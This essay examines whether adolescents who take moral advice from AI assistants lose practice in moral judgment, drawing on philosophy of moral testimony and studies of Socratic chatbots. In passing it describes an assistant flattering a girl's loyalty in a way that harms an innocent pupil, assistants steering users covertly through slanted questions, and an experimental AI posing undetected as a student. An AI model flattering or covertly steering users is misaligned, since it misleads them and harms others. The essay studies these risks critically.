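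People also have to practise moral judgment in everyday life, however often they ask an assistant for advice. At lunch, a boy may have a few seconds to decide whether to laugh at a joke about someone at the next table, or whether to let the friend standing in front of him copy his homework. He could ask an assistant about either choice afterwards, but he would already have made it. The students in Turkey, by contrast, could hand every problem in a practice session to the AI.

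An assistant can replace only a small part of most adolescents' moral practice. Few seem to ask one for personal advice often, and the pupils in Tennessee mostly ignored a tutor that was one click away. Someone who asks an assistant about a quarrel every few months therefore seems unlikely to be harmed as much as students were in the Turkish experiment.

A regular user might lose important practice in moral judgment even if she asks an assistant about only a few of her decisions. People probably consult it about problems that have two sides, upset them and leave them time to think, such as whether to report a friend, rather than about whether to return a borrowed pen. Those harder problems also require the coordination many adolescents are still learning. A fourteen-year-old who made nearly all her moral decisions herself, but took the hard ones to an assistant and followed its verdicts,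 would get plenty of practice at judging quickly but very little at weighing one claim against another.

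## If the advice is sound, what is lost by relying on it?

Suppose the girl in the exam case has an assistant whose moral advice is nearly always right. It doesn't flatter her, and it asks about anything she leaves out. It tells her to go to a teacher that day. She does, and the school clears the other pupil. Without it, she might have agonised for a week or kept quiet. The other pupil is better off because the girl asked the assistant, and has no reason to mind if the girl never understood its advice.

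Some philosophers think that someone who relies on sound moral advice still loses something. They were debating this before ChatGPT existed, as part of the debate about moral testimony, which means telling someone what is right or wrong. They mostly had adults in mind, so their arguments need testing before anyone applies them to adolescents.

### An adviser that starts from the user's values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) argue in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* that people often fall short of their own moral standards. They miss relevant facts, biases distort their judgment, and a weak will or a bad temper stops them from doing what they think right. Software could help with much of this. For example, someone who cares about animals could say so, and the software would find a restaurant that avoids meat from intensive farms.

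The proposal borrows from the philosopher Roderick Firth, who described an "ideal observer" that knows every non-moral fact, has no personal stake or passions, and judges consistently. Firth's observer would apply one standard to everyone, whereas the artificial moral advisor would tell each user what she ought to do given her own principles. Experts would set some limits, such as never recommending stealing.

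Giubilini and Savulescu think relying on sound AI moral advice would increase people's autonomy, because they would act more often on values they hold. The advice might also lead them to reconsider those values. A woman who wanted to do as much good as possible might learn that, by her own principle, she should give away half her income. She could then decide to give more than before, or conclude that her principle is too demanding.

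The plan suits adults with settled values better than adolescents. If users couldn't state their principles, the software would work out rules from their answers about particular situations and store them. But in the American interviews, 14-year-olds were much more likely than 16-year-olds to side with the finder of the dropped $10. An adviser that recorded a boy's principles at 14 might keep applying a view he would otherwise have outgrown, unless the experts' limits ruled that view out. Giubilini and Savulescu also want the adviser to suggest other values and help users develop. That would reduce the problem, but the adviser would then be shaping the boy's values as well as applying them.

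### Hills's argument

The philosopher Alison Hills thinks that even a perfectly reliable verdict leaves something out. Her argument, which she summarises in *Moral Testimony* (2013), has roughly five steps:

1. Acting well takes more than doing the right thing. A person also has to do it for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, she has to grasp why the act is right.
3. Grasping why includes being able to explain it and to judge similar new cases.
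4. Someone who only hears a verdict does not gain these abilities, because they take practice.
5. So someone who acts on a verdict alone may do the right thing, but she does not act well.

Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and the other out of self-interest, and held that only the first deserves moral credit. Hills adds a third, who gives the right change only because someone told him to. He may mean well, but she thinks his act lacks full moral worth because he is not responding to the reasons that make it right.

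Hills calls the grasp of why something is right "moral understanding" and defines it by six abilities. Suppose the girl ought to go to a teacher because the school will otherwise punish someone who did nothing wrong. If she understands this, she can:

- follow the explanation when someone else gives it;
- explain it in her own words, for example to her friend;
- reach the conclusion herself once she knows that an innocent pupil faces punishment;
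- reach a similar conclusion in a similar case, such as when a caretaker gets the blame for a window her brother broke;
- pick out the right reason if she has only the conclusion, instead of saying that she might get into trouble;
- pick out the right reason in the caretaker's case too.

If the assistant says only "Tell a teacher", the girl knows what to do this time. She may not notice that the caretaker's case is similar, and when her friend asks why she told, she can only say that the assistant advised it. Routley (2024) reports in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem* that Hills considers moral understanding the only way to do the right thing reliably, and essential for justifying ourselves to others. A sound assistant could also help the girl do the right thing reliably, but only when she consulted it.

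### Testing the steps on adolescents

The claim about moral credit is open to doubt. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines two people who learn from a priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Sally seems to act for the right reason, even though she learned it from someone else.

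Sliwa (*In defense of moral testimony*, 2012) finds it odd to worry about full moral credit at all. She compares it to asking whether a poor swimmer deserves full credit for saving a child by calling a friend to jump in. What a fourteen-year-old will be able to do at twenty matters more, and that doesn't depend on how much credit she earns today.

Hills's account of understanding may also require too much explanation. Howell describes a woman called Ursula who reliably does the right thing, feels appropriately about it and gives good advice, but cannot say much about her reasons. Many kind adolescents are like her. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa adds that Hills leaves out the importance of first-hand experience. Linda, who joined in mocking her former best friend, could probably have explained beforehand why mockery is wrong. She learned something more when she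 heard that Karen had cried all the time. But even if these objections are right, adolescents still need to be able to judge new cases, as Ursula can, whether or not they are good at explaining themselves.

Whether a verdict supplies understanding depends on what comes with it. Hills's argument is about bare verdicts, but Sliwa points out that a speaker can also say why an act is wrong, for example because it is cruel. Listeners can contribute too. The philosopher Kenneth Boyd argues in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* that testimony is sometimes cooperative, meaning that what the listener learns depends in large part on what she already thinks.

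This claim therefore applies most to younger adolescents. A sixteen-year-old who can already weigh friendship against fairness may understand the advice "Tell a teacher", while a thirteen-year-old who cannot yet weigh them may simply accept it. Giving her reasons might not help enough, since even adults in the laptop study were not significantly more persuaded when a recommendation came with good reasons.

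### What deference does to character

Howell explains the problem with deference differently. He imagines an app called Google Morals that answers moral questions as reliably as Google Maps gives directions. Most people would happily depend on Google Maps, but depending on Google Morals seems worse. Howell thinks this is because a belief that rests only on someone else's word stays cut off from the rest of a person's character.

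His analogy is a person who believes an expert's claim that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera but feels nothing when listening to it. Similarly, the girl could learn that she owes something to the accused pupil without feeling any concern for them, and so might lack the motivation to act. She might also fail to notice that her new belief conflicts with others she holds, such as a rule against ever reporting friends. Howell adds that people with such disconnected beliefs are hard to predict and therefore hard to trust. The philosopher Roger Crisp also objects that moral deference is unvirtuous, according to a survey of the debate by Landes and colleagues.

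Howell claims only that it would be better not to need to defer, and he considers some kinds of deference worse than others. He does not think that deferring is always wrong, or even that people should do it less. The girl could ask whether schools usually go easier on pupils who own up, which is a question of fact. She could ask what follows from her own belief in both loyalty and fairness. Or she could ask whether it matters at all if an innocent person is punished, though needing an answer to that would suggest that something had already gone wrong in her upbringing.

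Hills replies that people can work out for themselves that something is right and still not care about it. A belief taken on trust can also fit well with a person's other beliefs, and the feelings may follow later. Howell accepts that a belief can be more or less integrated with a person's other beliefs and feelings, and notes that we call an adolescent's character "not yet fully formed". A fourteen-year-old has plenty of time to integrate beliefs she took on trust, but if she never does, she could miss out on more development than an adult would.

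### Many people with the same adviser

Relying on one adviser could also make a group's judgment worse, even if it helped each member. Suppose five friends each answer hard moral questions correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and they go with the majority, the group is right about 94% of the time. Now suppose they all follow the same assistant, which is right 90% of the time. Each friend is right more often than before, but the group is right slightly less often, because nobody disagrees when the assistant is wrong.

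Real friends seldom take votes, and they influence one another, so their mistakes are not independent. The example still shows why replacing many fallible judges with one better judge can have a drawback. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, makes a related objection, which Landes and colleagues summarise as the worry that deference limits what people contribute to their moral community. If the girl and her classmate had both accepted the assistant's view, the classmate would have had less reason to question the girl's rule about loyalty.

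On the other side, Jones and Schroeter (2014) argue that people who deliberate together sometimes have to defer to one another, and that too much trust in one's own judgment can derail the discussion. But they mean deference between people who are still talking to each other.

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor would partly address the worry about uniformity, because a Catholic and a utilitarian would give it different principles and get different advice. Experts would still set the same limits for everyone. Adolescents with less settled principles would also give the advisor less guidance, so its defaults might influence them more. Existing assistants can give different verdicts on the same quarrel when users describe it differently, but that kind of variety doesn't help a group notice its mistakes. Whether assistants are making adolescents reason more alike is an empirical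 question that these arguments cannot settle.

### When it is wrong to ignore a better judge

Sliwa denies that there is a general problem with moral testimony. In one of her examples, a girl called Susan has friends who are playing pranks on a new classmate. They insist they are only teasing, but Susan fears it may be bullying. She knows she is likely to make excuses for her friends, so she asks someone else. Thinking harder might not help, because the same bias could affect that thinking too.

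Other people may also be better at making some moral distinctions because they have had more practice. Sliwa suggests that someone who grew up with many siblings may notice unfairness more easily. An adviser can therefore be worth following even when the person asking has no bias.

Sliwa says that someone who has good reason to think an adviser is more likely to be right is blameworthy for ignoring the advice. Ignoring it to earn more moral credit would be even worse. In *Moral Deference*, the philosopher David Enoch argues that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires them to defer. The person at risk is usually somebody else. If the girl turned down sound advice so that she could develop her own judgment, she would put the accused pupil at greater risk of being wronged.

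Sliwa thinks the examples used against moral testimony seem troubling for other reasons. A man who phones a friend to ask whether a drowning child matters more than his new suit is alarming because he doesn't already know. Asking one friend whether eating meat is wrong is a poor way to find out because thoughtful people disagree about it. Some people only appear to be asking for advice. They want someone to blame if things go wrong, or have so little confidence that they let another person run their life. Sliwa agrees this is a problem, but says they are handing over their decisions, not learning what is right.

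Even if Sliwa is right about moral testimony, some teenagers who feel they need to consult a chatbot before making decisions may be giving up choices they ought to make themselves.

Her argument also deals with one decision at a time. For any particular problem, following the better judge may be best for everyone involved. But if that left a girl with too little practice to judge hard problems alone as an adult, people she had not yet met would be worse off. The need for practice does not justify leaving an innocent pupil in trouble, but most adolescent quarrels are less serious and can wait a day, and a mistake is often easy to put right. In those cases, a worse answer that the girl reached herself could do her more good in the long run.

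### Deference as an apprenticeship

Hardly anyone objects to moral deference in young children. Howell thinks children must defer to become moral agents, though he suspects that parents shape them more by encouraging and discouraging behaviour than by telling them what is right. Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, argues that philosophers should take seriously the idea that all justified moral belief starts from what other people tell us.

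Hills accepts that children may defer, and in a passage that Sliwa quotes, she limits her claim to people who have "reached maturity as an adult". Adolescents fall somewhere between the two. A twelve-year-old doesn't need to be told that unprovoked hitting is wrong, but she may well need help when fairness conflicts with friendship. Deferring is easiest to excuse on questions like that, but they are also the ones she most needs to practice answering.

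The girl might be able to follow the assistant's advice now and work out later why it was right. Sliwa compares moral judgment to reading X-rays. A trainee doctor asks an experienced colleague about unclear images and gradually learns to tell harmless patches from signs of disease. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a post on the blog *Philosophy, et cetera*, argues that accepting reliable testimony does not reduce anyone's understanding and may indirectly help it. The mistake would be to settle for the answer without trying to understand it.

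But the trainee looks at each X-ray herself, and her colleagues expect her to read them alone one day. She would learn much less if she received only finished reports. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot could also have worked backwards from its answers, but most of them apparently copied. Deference probably works as an apprenticeship only if something leads the learner to look for the reasons and she gets less help as she improves. In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) warn that people who follow unexplained advice will be no better at judging once the adviser is gone.

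In *Moral testimony*, Hills (2019) distinguishes teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, which gives her first-hand knowledge. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai illustrate a similar distinction with a man who can either tell a woman that it is raining or point out of the window so that she sees it for herself. An assistant could likewise tell the girl what to do or help her see the reason for herself.

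### A trusted grandmother

Few people would be disturbed if the girl instead asked her grandmother and accepted the answer just as readily, yet most of the arguments against deference would still apply.

One difference is accountability. If the grandmother's advice goes badly, she will probably hear about it and may have to explain herself to the girl's parents. This gives her a reason to be careful, and she and the girl can talk about what she got wrong. A company may have to answer to a court for harm its assistant does, but nobody there will talk with the girl if she loses a friend after following the assistant's advice.

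The grandmother also shares part of the girl's life. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* notes that people who ask for moral advice often want closeness more than instruction, and that an AI has no lived experience to draw on. The grandmother may once have reported a friend herself and can say what she lost by it. The girl can also see whether her grandmother follows her own advice. Sreenivasen (2023) argues that moral deference is easier to defend in matters of virtue, and is particularly interested in deference to people who exemplify it. An adolescent can learn from such a person how to apologise or stay calm when someone is unfair, as well as what is right or wrong.

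The grandmother also knows the girl. She may remember that the girl tends to accuse people too quickly, or that this friend has let her down before. An assistant could learn some of this. The adviser Giubilini and Savulescu propose would learn its user's values, and people close to her could add their own. But an assistant would depend largely on what people told it, whereas the grandmother has watched the girl grow up.

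The grandmother may still be wrong. She may be prejudiced, take the girl's side too easily, or know nothing about how a rumour spreads online. Some adolescents have no such person to ask, and some would get much better advice from an assistant than from their families. A girl who obeyed a wise grandmother in everything until she was eighteen would also get little practice in judging for herself, though her grandmother would probably notice long before then and start asking her what she thought.

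## Do questions from an AI develop reasoning better than answers do?

A grandmother who noticed that the girl was relying on her could start asking questions instead of giving verdicts. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an AI that would ask questions from the start. They object to advisers like Giubilini and Savulescu's, which recommend whatever fits the user's own values. A person could follow such an adviser for years without understanding how her values led to its recommendations, and she would have little reason to question those values.

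### A machine in the role of Socrates

In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates compares himself to a midwife because he only helps other people give birth to their own ideas. The assistant that Lara and Deckers describe would likewise leave the user "the first and the final word". The girl in the exam case would propose an answer, such as keeping quiet. The assistant would ask about any weak points it found, and she would decide whether to change her mind.

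If the girl assumed that the accused pupil would get off with a warning, the assistant would ask what evidence she had. If she appealed to loyalty, it would ask what she meant by that. It would point out fallacies and contradictions, and show her where her view differed from common opinion or the main ethical theories. It might also monitor her body and surroundings, and warn her when she was too tired or hungry to decide well. Once she had decided, it could advise her on how to act.

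Simpler software of this kind already existed. One program presented the real case of Dax Cowart, who was severely burned and wanted doctors to stop treating him. It showed interviews with Cowart, his mother, his doctor and his lawyer. Every so often, it asked users whether to let him die, then showed them information that might make them reconsider.

*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) develops the idea into an assistant called SocrAI. It would assess how well a user reasons but stay neutral about her values. It would also help her imagine what other people think and feel, perhaps in virtual reality, but not try to make her care about them, because that would favour particular values. The aim is for her to learn to decide critically without the assistant.

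Lara considers the objection that this would produce people who can argue for anything. He replies that many positions fail when people have to be consistent, clear and factually accurate. The girl's rule that friends never report each other is inconsistent if she would want someone to speak up for her. But a person can be consistent and callous. If she would accept the blame herself in the same situation, SocrAI would find no contradiction, even though the other pupil would still be in trouble.

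An adolescent who reasons well may still not act on her conclusions. Lara thinks people are more willing to act on conclusions they have worked to reach. In a paper on designing artificial moral advisors, Landes and colleagues argue that people need someone to inspire them to act morally as well as tell them how. Inspiring people would be difficult for a strictly neutral assistant.

### Several advisers who disagree

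In *AI Moral Enhancement*, Volkman and Gabriels (2023) point out that the real Socrates had his own philosophical views and was not neutral. They think people improve their moral judgment by engaging with a variety of such views, so they propose a set of "AI mentors", each representing a different tradition or thinker, such as the Stoic Epictetus or Confucius. The mentors would argue with the user and possibly with one another. Volkman and Gabriels compare the system to a library, since no competent philosopher would tell anyone to learn all about morality from a single book.

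SocrAI would mainly train people to find errors in their own reasoning, while the mentors are meant to develop practical wisdom. Volkman and Gabriels would measure progress toward it as they would a philosophy student's progress, by how clearly, convincingly, deeply and sensitively someone takes part in the discussion.

In the exam case, one mentor might argue that a true friend would press the cheat to own up, while another might argue that the accused pupil's claim comes first. Deciding how much weight each argument deserved would give the girl practice in coordination, the skill that many 12- to 14-year-olds still lack, so it could help them or overwhelm them. Volkman and Gabriels accept that competing perspectives may make moral improvement harder, and they think a philosopher's proper role is to make things harder. But the undergraduates in Berkowitz's study gained most from a partner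 who was only slightly ahead of them, so a thirteen-year-old might learn little from a debate between Epictetus and Confucius. She could also listen only to the mentor who agreed with her.

Volkman and Gabriels leave it to future research to find out whether talking to such mentors would improve anyone's moral thinking.

### An AI in the discussion group

A direct test would have some adolescents discuss moral problems with an AI that asks questions and others with an AI that gives answers. Both groups would then reason about new problems without the AI. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, and the closest experiment tested university students.

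In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) asked 217 students aged 18 to 27 what a self-driving car should do in an emergency. The car could swerve, killing its passenger but saving ten pedestrians; stay on course, protecting the passenger; or choose at random. Each student picked an option and explained why, discussed the problem online for ten minutes in a group of three, and then answered again alone.

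In two thirds of the groups, one of the three members was an AI posing as a student. The AI came in two versions: a supportive one that had a warm tone and looked for consensus, and a contrarian one that questioned ideas and raised alternatives. Fewer than three in ten students recognised that their group included an AI. The researchers measured the share of each student's claims that came with a reason or a qualification, such as "in some cases".

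| Group | Claims with a reason or qualification | Estimated chance of changing one's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Three students | 76% | 17% |
| Two students and a supportive AI | 86% | 21% |
| Two students and a contrarian AI | 77% | 30% |

The supportive AI significantly improved students' claims compared with the all-human groups, but the contrarian AI did not. Neither AI significantly affected decisions, which depended mostly on what students had chosen before the discussion. The clearest difference in the students' wording was slightly more talk of care, which was already the most common concern in every group. This gives little support to Jin and colleagues' suggestion that the contrarian AI broadened the range of moral concerns.

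The explanations that students wrote after the discussion are better evidence about learning, because students wrote them alone. Jin and colleagues scored the variety of moral concerns in these explanations, and the AI made no reliable difference. The score did not measure whether students gave reasons, so it could have missed some benefit. Still, there is no clear sign that the supportive AI's effect carried over even to the same dilemma a few minutes later. The researchers do not claim that one short discussion affects moral development.

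Kohlberg's theory suggests that the contrarian AI should have helped more, since it challenged people's views. But support also predicted children's progress in the families Walker and Taylor studied, and people may explain themselves more fully when they don't feel under attack. Each group in the experiment also included another student who could object, whereas a teenager alone with a supportive assistant has nobody to do that.

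Groups with either kind of AI drifted less from one moral theme to another. Jin and colleagues note that this can mean better focus or premature agreement. In *Ethics Training Agents* (2026), people who discussed ethics with an AI facilitator and AI participants reported similar benefits. They said the facilitator's summaries reduced their mental effort, and the AI participants' opinions helped them understand what to do at each stage. This help could also deprive learners of practice in summarising other people's views, and a learner who can see what kind of opinion fits may offer that instead of her own.

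### Socratic dialogue about politics

*Beyond argumentation* describes two much larger Stanford experiments, with 5,000 participants, that tested whether Socratic dialogue with a chatbot affects political opinions. The chatbot asked people to give arguments for their position. In the first experiment, people with extreme views on gun regulation based on mental health became more moderate. The dialogue had a larger effect than writing down one's reflections or using an AI that helped with emotions or grammar.

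The second experiment compared the Socratic chatbot with the grammar tool on abortion, handguns and voter identification. Again, people with extreme views moderated them. They also endorsed fewer extreme comments and made more donations across party lines.

The transcripts suggest that people became more moderate because they considered other perspectives more, not because their arguments improved. Evidence that the effects lasted a month was mixed, and people barely changed their opinions on issues they had not discussed with the chatbot. If they had learned a general habit of considering other perspectives, those opinions would probably have changed too. People seem to have reconsidered particular opinions without becoming better at reasoning.

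A moderate view isn't always better, either. If the girl was certain from the start that no one should take the blame for someone else's cheating, she would gain nothing by compromising with her friend. The experiments also didn't include a chatbot that gave answers, so they don't show whether asking people for their arguments changes more minds than presenting arguments to them.

### What school pupils gained from questions

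Since July 2025, ChatGPT has had a study mode that asks guiding questions and checks a user's understanding before moving on, according to Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Study Mode Is Designed To Help You Learn*. *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* reports a randomised trial of this mode with 90 tenth-graders (usually aged 15 or 16). One group learned science by arguing from evidence, another used the same method with study mode, and a third served as a control.

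Pupils who used study mode improved more than both other groups in scientific argumentation and critical thinking. They also became more confident in their abilities, but not significantly better at managing their own learning. Arguing from evidence is closer to moral reasoning than solving equations is, so the result is promising. But no group used ChatGPT in its ordinary mode, so the pupils might have gained as much from an AI that gave answers.

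In *The Impact of Large Language Models on Students*, Blasco and Charisi compared a Socratic chatbot with a non-Socratic one among 122 pupils aged 14 to 18 from two high schools. Pupils with the Socratic chatbot interacted with it more, but they did not learn significantly more, and a larger share of them found it less helpful. When the researchers took the AI away, pupils in general struggled to apply what they had learned to new situations.

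In another task, all the pupils saw an AI's estimate of the value of some coins in a jar before making their own. Those who also saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning guessed more accurately, though this doesn't show that they became better at estimating. By contrast, good reasons made little difference to adults in the laptop study. Reasons may help more when people can use them to check an estimate.

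Essay writing is closer to moral reasoning, because students have to defend a position and answer objections. In *Thinking Is Not Writing* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026), 65 secondary-school students revised argumentative essays with either a Socratic chatbot called MAIKE or a general one based on the same language model. MAIKE looks for weaknesses in an essay, generates eight possible questions and picks one to discuss. It then helps the student plan a revision but does not write any of it.

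Students who used MAIKE spent more of their conversations on ideas than those who used a general chatbot. About 40% of all the students improved their scores, and those who used ideas from the conversation in their revisions tended to gain more. The study was exploratory and does not establish that MAIKE led to better essays than the general chatbot.

Favero and colleagues also cite more favourable results. Namaziandost and Teng found larger gains in critical thinking and argumentation with a Socratic agent than with a generic chatbot or no AI. Danry and others found that people identified flawed statements more accurately when an AI gave feedback as questions instead of explanations. That experiment shows that questions can make people think while the AI is helping them, which is easier to achieve than a lasting improvement.

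### Fences and nuclear safety

Two experiments outside schools reached opposite results, and the differences between them suggest when questions work. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) studied 400 American adults, averaging about 40 years old, who could not write a simple equation for the fencing around a field. They practised on three similar problems, including one in which a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gap for a gate. The answer is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

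After each attempt, some participants saw only the correct equation. Others also read an explanation, which was either general or partly about their own mistake. The rest chatted with a Socratic tutor. If someone forgot the gate, for example, the tutor might have asked whether the whole boundary needed a fence.

Participants with the tutor corrected 64% of their errors during the chat. On test questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations. Neither kind of explanation was reliably better than just seeing the correct equation. The researchers had expected the tutor to take much longer without improving learning, and to make the work feel more burdensome. It took almost twice as long, but its users found the session more interesting and less frustrating than the other participants did.

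Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes found in *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context* that a Socratic chatbot did worse than an unrestricted one. Fifty people watched a video about nuclear safety procedures and took a test. They then practised with an unrestricted chatbot, a Socratic one that gave hints but no final answers, or a program that adjusted the difficulty according to their brain signals. They took a second test immediately afterwards.

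Scores rose most with the unrestricted chatbot, by over 0.8 standard deviations more than with either alternative. This difference is large but uncertain, because there were so few participants. Most people with the unrestricted chatbot just used it to get answers. Those with the Socratic chatbot at first reasoned through its hints, but gradually disengaged.

The researchers attribute the unrestricted chatbot's success to the test being given immediately, and do not think its users learned more deeply. Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the Turkish students with the plain chatbot did worse in exams that were just as immediate. The kind of material probably matters more. Someone who looks up a safety rule has the fact she needs for the test, but someone who copies a solution may not have learned the method for the next problem. Moral judgment is more like a method than a fact,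 since the girl will rarely face exactly the same quarrel twice.

The fencing tutor had other advantages. It made people attempt each problem before it helped, and started a conversation without being asked. It also had the correct equation, so it could tell when someone had finished. An assistant discussing loyalty has no such equation, so it might keep asking questions after the girl had reached a reasonable view.

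### Steering by asking

An assistant can steer people by asking questions, as the chatbot did in Teng and colleagues' experiment. In the exam case, it could ask how the accused pupil feels or how the friend would feel if the girl reported her. Both questions are fair, but asking only one would be taking a side.

SocrAI's neutrality would not remove this problem, because it would still have to choose which weaknesses to raise first. MAIKE makes a small choice of this kind when it selects one question out of eight. A verdict at least shows the girl what the assistant favours, so she can disagree. When she reaches the same conclusion by answering questions, she may not notice any pressure. Lara expects users to see their conclusions as their own and so be more motivated to act on them. That is an advantage if the questions were fair, but if they were slanted, the girl might defend the assistant's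 opinion as her own.

The Stanford experiments give some support to this worry. Participants felt equally in control whichever tool they used, even though the Socratic chatbot moved extreme opinions more than the others. The effects were concentrated among people who were less confident at the start, took more cues from political elites and had little contact with the other party. An unsure fourteen-year-old may be just as easy to influence, but the experiments don't show this. They also don't show that anyone was manipulated, since people can willingly change their minds after considering another perspective.

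Lara suggests letting users pause at any time and ask where the assistant's information comes from. Lara also advises against making the assistant look like a person or an animal, or imitate emotions, because users might become attached to it and so be easier to manipulate. But many young adolescents might not want such an assistant, given the preference for a friendlier style in Kim, Xie and Yang's experiment.

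Mentors who disagree would give the girl a different kind of protection. Each would argue openly for its own view, so she could hear one mentor's objections to another's argument. This would work only if she kept listening after she heard something she liked.

### Getting a question instead of an answer

A teenager who asks a plain question may find an assistant evasive if it replies only with questions. In *Challenges and Opportunities of Moderating Usage of Large Language Models in Education* (2023), students whose chatbot gave only hints scored lower than students in every other condition. Several tried to get it to give them answers. The researchers concluded that a chatbot has to answer questions to avoid frustrating people, and suggested a button for switching between hints and answers.

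Questions can also be stressful. *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026) found that high-school students showed the most signs of processing the material when an AI acted as a tutor, but also the most stress. They showed the least of both when it solved problems for them. Brain recordings showed no significant differences between the modes. Some stress may be reasonable when learning mathematics, but a girl who is already upset about losing a friend may have less patience for it.

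Lara expects a Socratic assistant to discourage some users. In Plato's early dialogues, Socrates' partners often became tense or hostile when he exposed their ignorance. Lara hopes people will respond better to an assistant that has no doctrine of its own and is meant only to help them think. But he accepts that people will use it only if they already believe, to some extent, that they should examine their lives. If he is right, the assistant may do least for adolescents who seldom reflect on what they do.

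People can dislike a method and still learn from it. In *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025), instructors tried a Socratic chatbot and one that gave long narrative replies. Only 39% gave the same answer when asked which they preferred and which had taught them more. Many preferred the narrative chatbot but said they had learned more from the Socratic one. The instructors were trying to improve their own work, so they had a reason to value being made to think.

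Participants in the fencing experiment also put up with questions, perhaps because most of their errors ended in a correct answer. Moral questions often don't end in a clear answer. After several rounds, the girl might understand her friend's position better but be less sure what to do. Volkman and Gabriels would count that as a possible outcome of honest inquiry, but she still has to decide before school the next morning.

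She can also leave at any time. The people who practised equations were paid for completing the session, and pupils in a classroom have a teacher nearby, but at home the girl can open another assistant and get a verdict in seconds. That assistant may well agree with her, and most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison preferred a verdict that agreed with them.

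## How should an assistant answer an adolescent's moral question?

An assistant that only asks questions may lose the girl in the exam case to one that tells her what she wants to hear. But designers can choose from more than questions and verdicts. When the girl first asks what to do, before she has told anyone about the cheating, an assistant might reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of reply | What the assistant writes | What she has to do |
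|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Tell a teacher what you know." | Follow it or ignore it |
| Verdict with reasons | "Tell a teacher. The school may punish someone who did nothing, and you can prevent that." | Check the reasons, if she wants to |
| Affirmation | "You're a loyal friend, and this isn't your mess. Nobody could blame you for staying out of it." | Nothing |
| Questions only | "What do you owe your friend? What do you owe the other pupil? What if the school were blaming you?" | Work out an answer alone |
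| Mixed | It asks what she is leaning towards and why. After she answers, it adds: "The other pupil may have no way to prove they didn't cheat. I think the school has to hear the truth soon, ideally from your friend. But I only know what you've told me, so tell me if I'm wrong. What could you say to your friend tonight?" | State a view, deal with an objection and plan a conversation |

Giving a verdict without reasons is the quickest way to help the accused pupil, but the girl can follow it without thinking the question through. She may well do that, as adults in the laptop study seemed to, and then have no explanation to give her friend.

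Reasons would give her something to say and a way to check the verdict, though they made little difference to the adults in that study.

When an assistant praises the girl for her loyalty, she doesn't have to make any effort and has little reason to think about the accused pupil again. That harms the other pupil. Adults who read approving replies about their own conduct were less willing to make amends than those who read disapproving ones.

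Asking an adolescent only questions leaves all the reasoning to her, which is good practice if she can do it. But questions alone did not seem to help the girls in Kruger's study, and the successful parents in Walker and Taylor's study gave support and better reasons as well as asking questions.

The mixed reply is meant to do what those parents did. The girl has to attempt an answer before she gets help, as users of the fencing tutor did. The assistant then tells her about the person she is most likely to overlook. It also says what it thinks, because describing the other side did not seem to be enough in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment. And it invites her to disagree, because girls in Kruger's study did better when they and their mothers commented on each other's ideas.

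This approach is still a guess. The evidence for it comes from adults learning algebra, adults describing conflicts, and girls aged 7 to 10 talking to their mothers. Nobody seems to have tested the combined approach on adolescents. Asking for the girl's view first may not prevent moral deference, since many of the Japanese adults gave up judgments they had already made.

### Giving an opinion and withdrawing help

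When an assistant should give its opinion depends partly on what other people could lose. If a girl's school will decide on a punishment the next morning, she needs the opinion that night, and practicing her own judgment can wait. If she is wondering whether to forgive a friend who forgot her birthday, a poor answer does little harm, so the assistant can let her think about it first.

How the assistant should answer also depends on how much thoughtful people disagree about the question. It can say plainly that an innocent pupil should not take the punishment. But it could give the reasons both for acting now and for allowing the friend more time to own up, and let the girl who asked decide. If she asks for its view, it should tell her, because an assistant that appears to have no view can still steer her through the questions it asks.

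Scaffolding requires the assistant to help less as an adolescent's moral reasoning improves, so the assistant needs some sign of improvement. Her messages could provide one. If she describes a quarrel and leaves out the other person's side, the assistant can supply it. After a few such conversations, it could ask who else her decision affects. Once she brings up the other person unprompted and weighs their claim against her own, it could ask only what she has decided and how that person might object. The number of conversations would be a worse guide, because someone can ask for advice twenty times and learn nothing. Her messages could also mislead the assistant if she has only learned which answers it approves.

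Gradually reducing help does little if an adolescent can always get the full answer. OpenAI already has this problem with schoolwork in ChatGPT for Teens, the version it launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. A tired pupil will often choose to get the answer rather than work through the steps, and Torney and Radesky point out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that the product's study tools sometimes leave that choice to the learner.

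Refusing to answer a moral question is harder to defend than refusing to answer a homework question. A teacher who sets homework can insist that students make an effort, but a girl asking about a quarrel isn't doing an assignment, and she can get a verdict elsewhere. If she insists on an answer, the assistant might as well give its opinion, along with the most important consideration she has missed, so that she still has something to weigh.

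### What to remember, and whom to suggest

An assistant with no memory of earlier conversations would treat every dilemma as the girl's first and could never reduce its help. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, argues that memory also helps ChatGPT recognise worrying patterns and avoid reinforcing harmful ones. When she asks a moral question, it might notice, as her mother would, that this is the third quarrel in which the girl has blamed somebody else. O'Leary, a vice-president at OpenAI, was supporting a bill that preserves uses of memory, and she gives no figures on how often it helps in this way.

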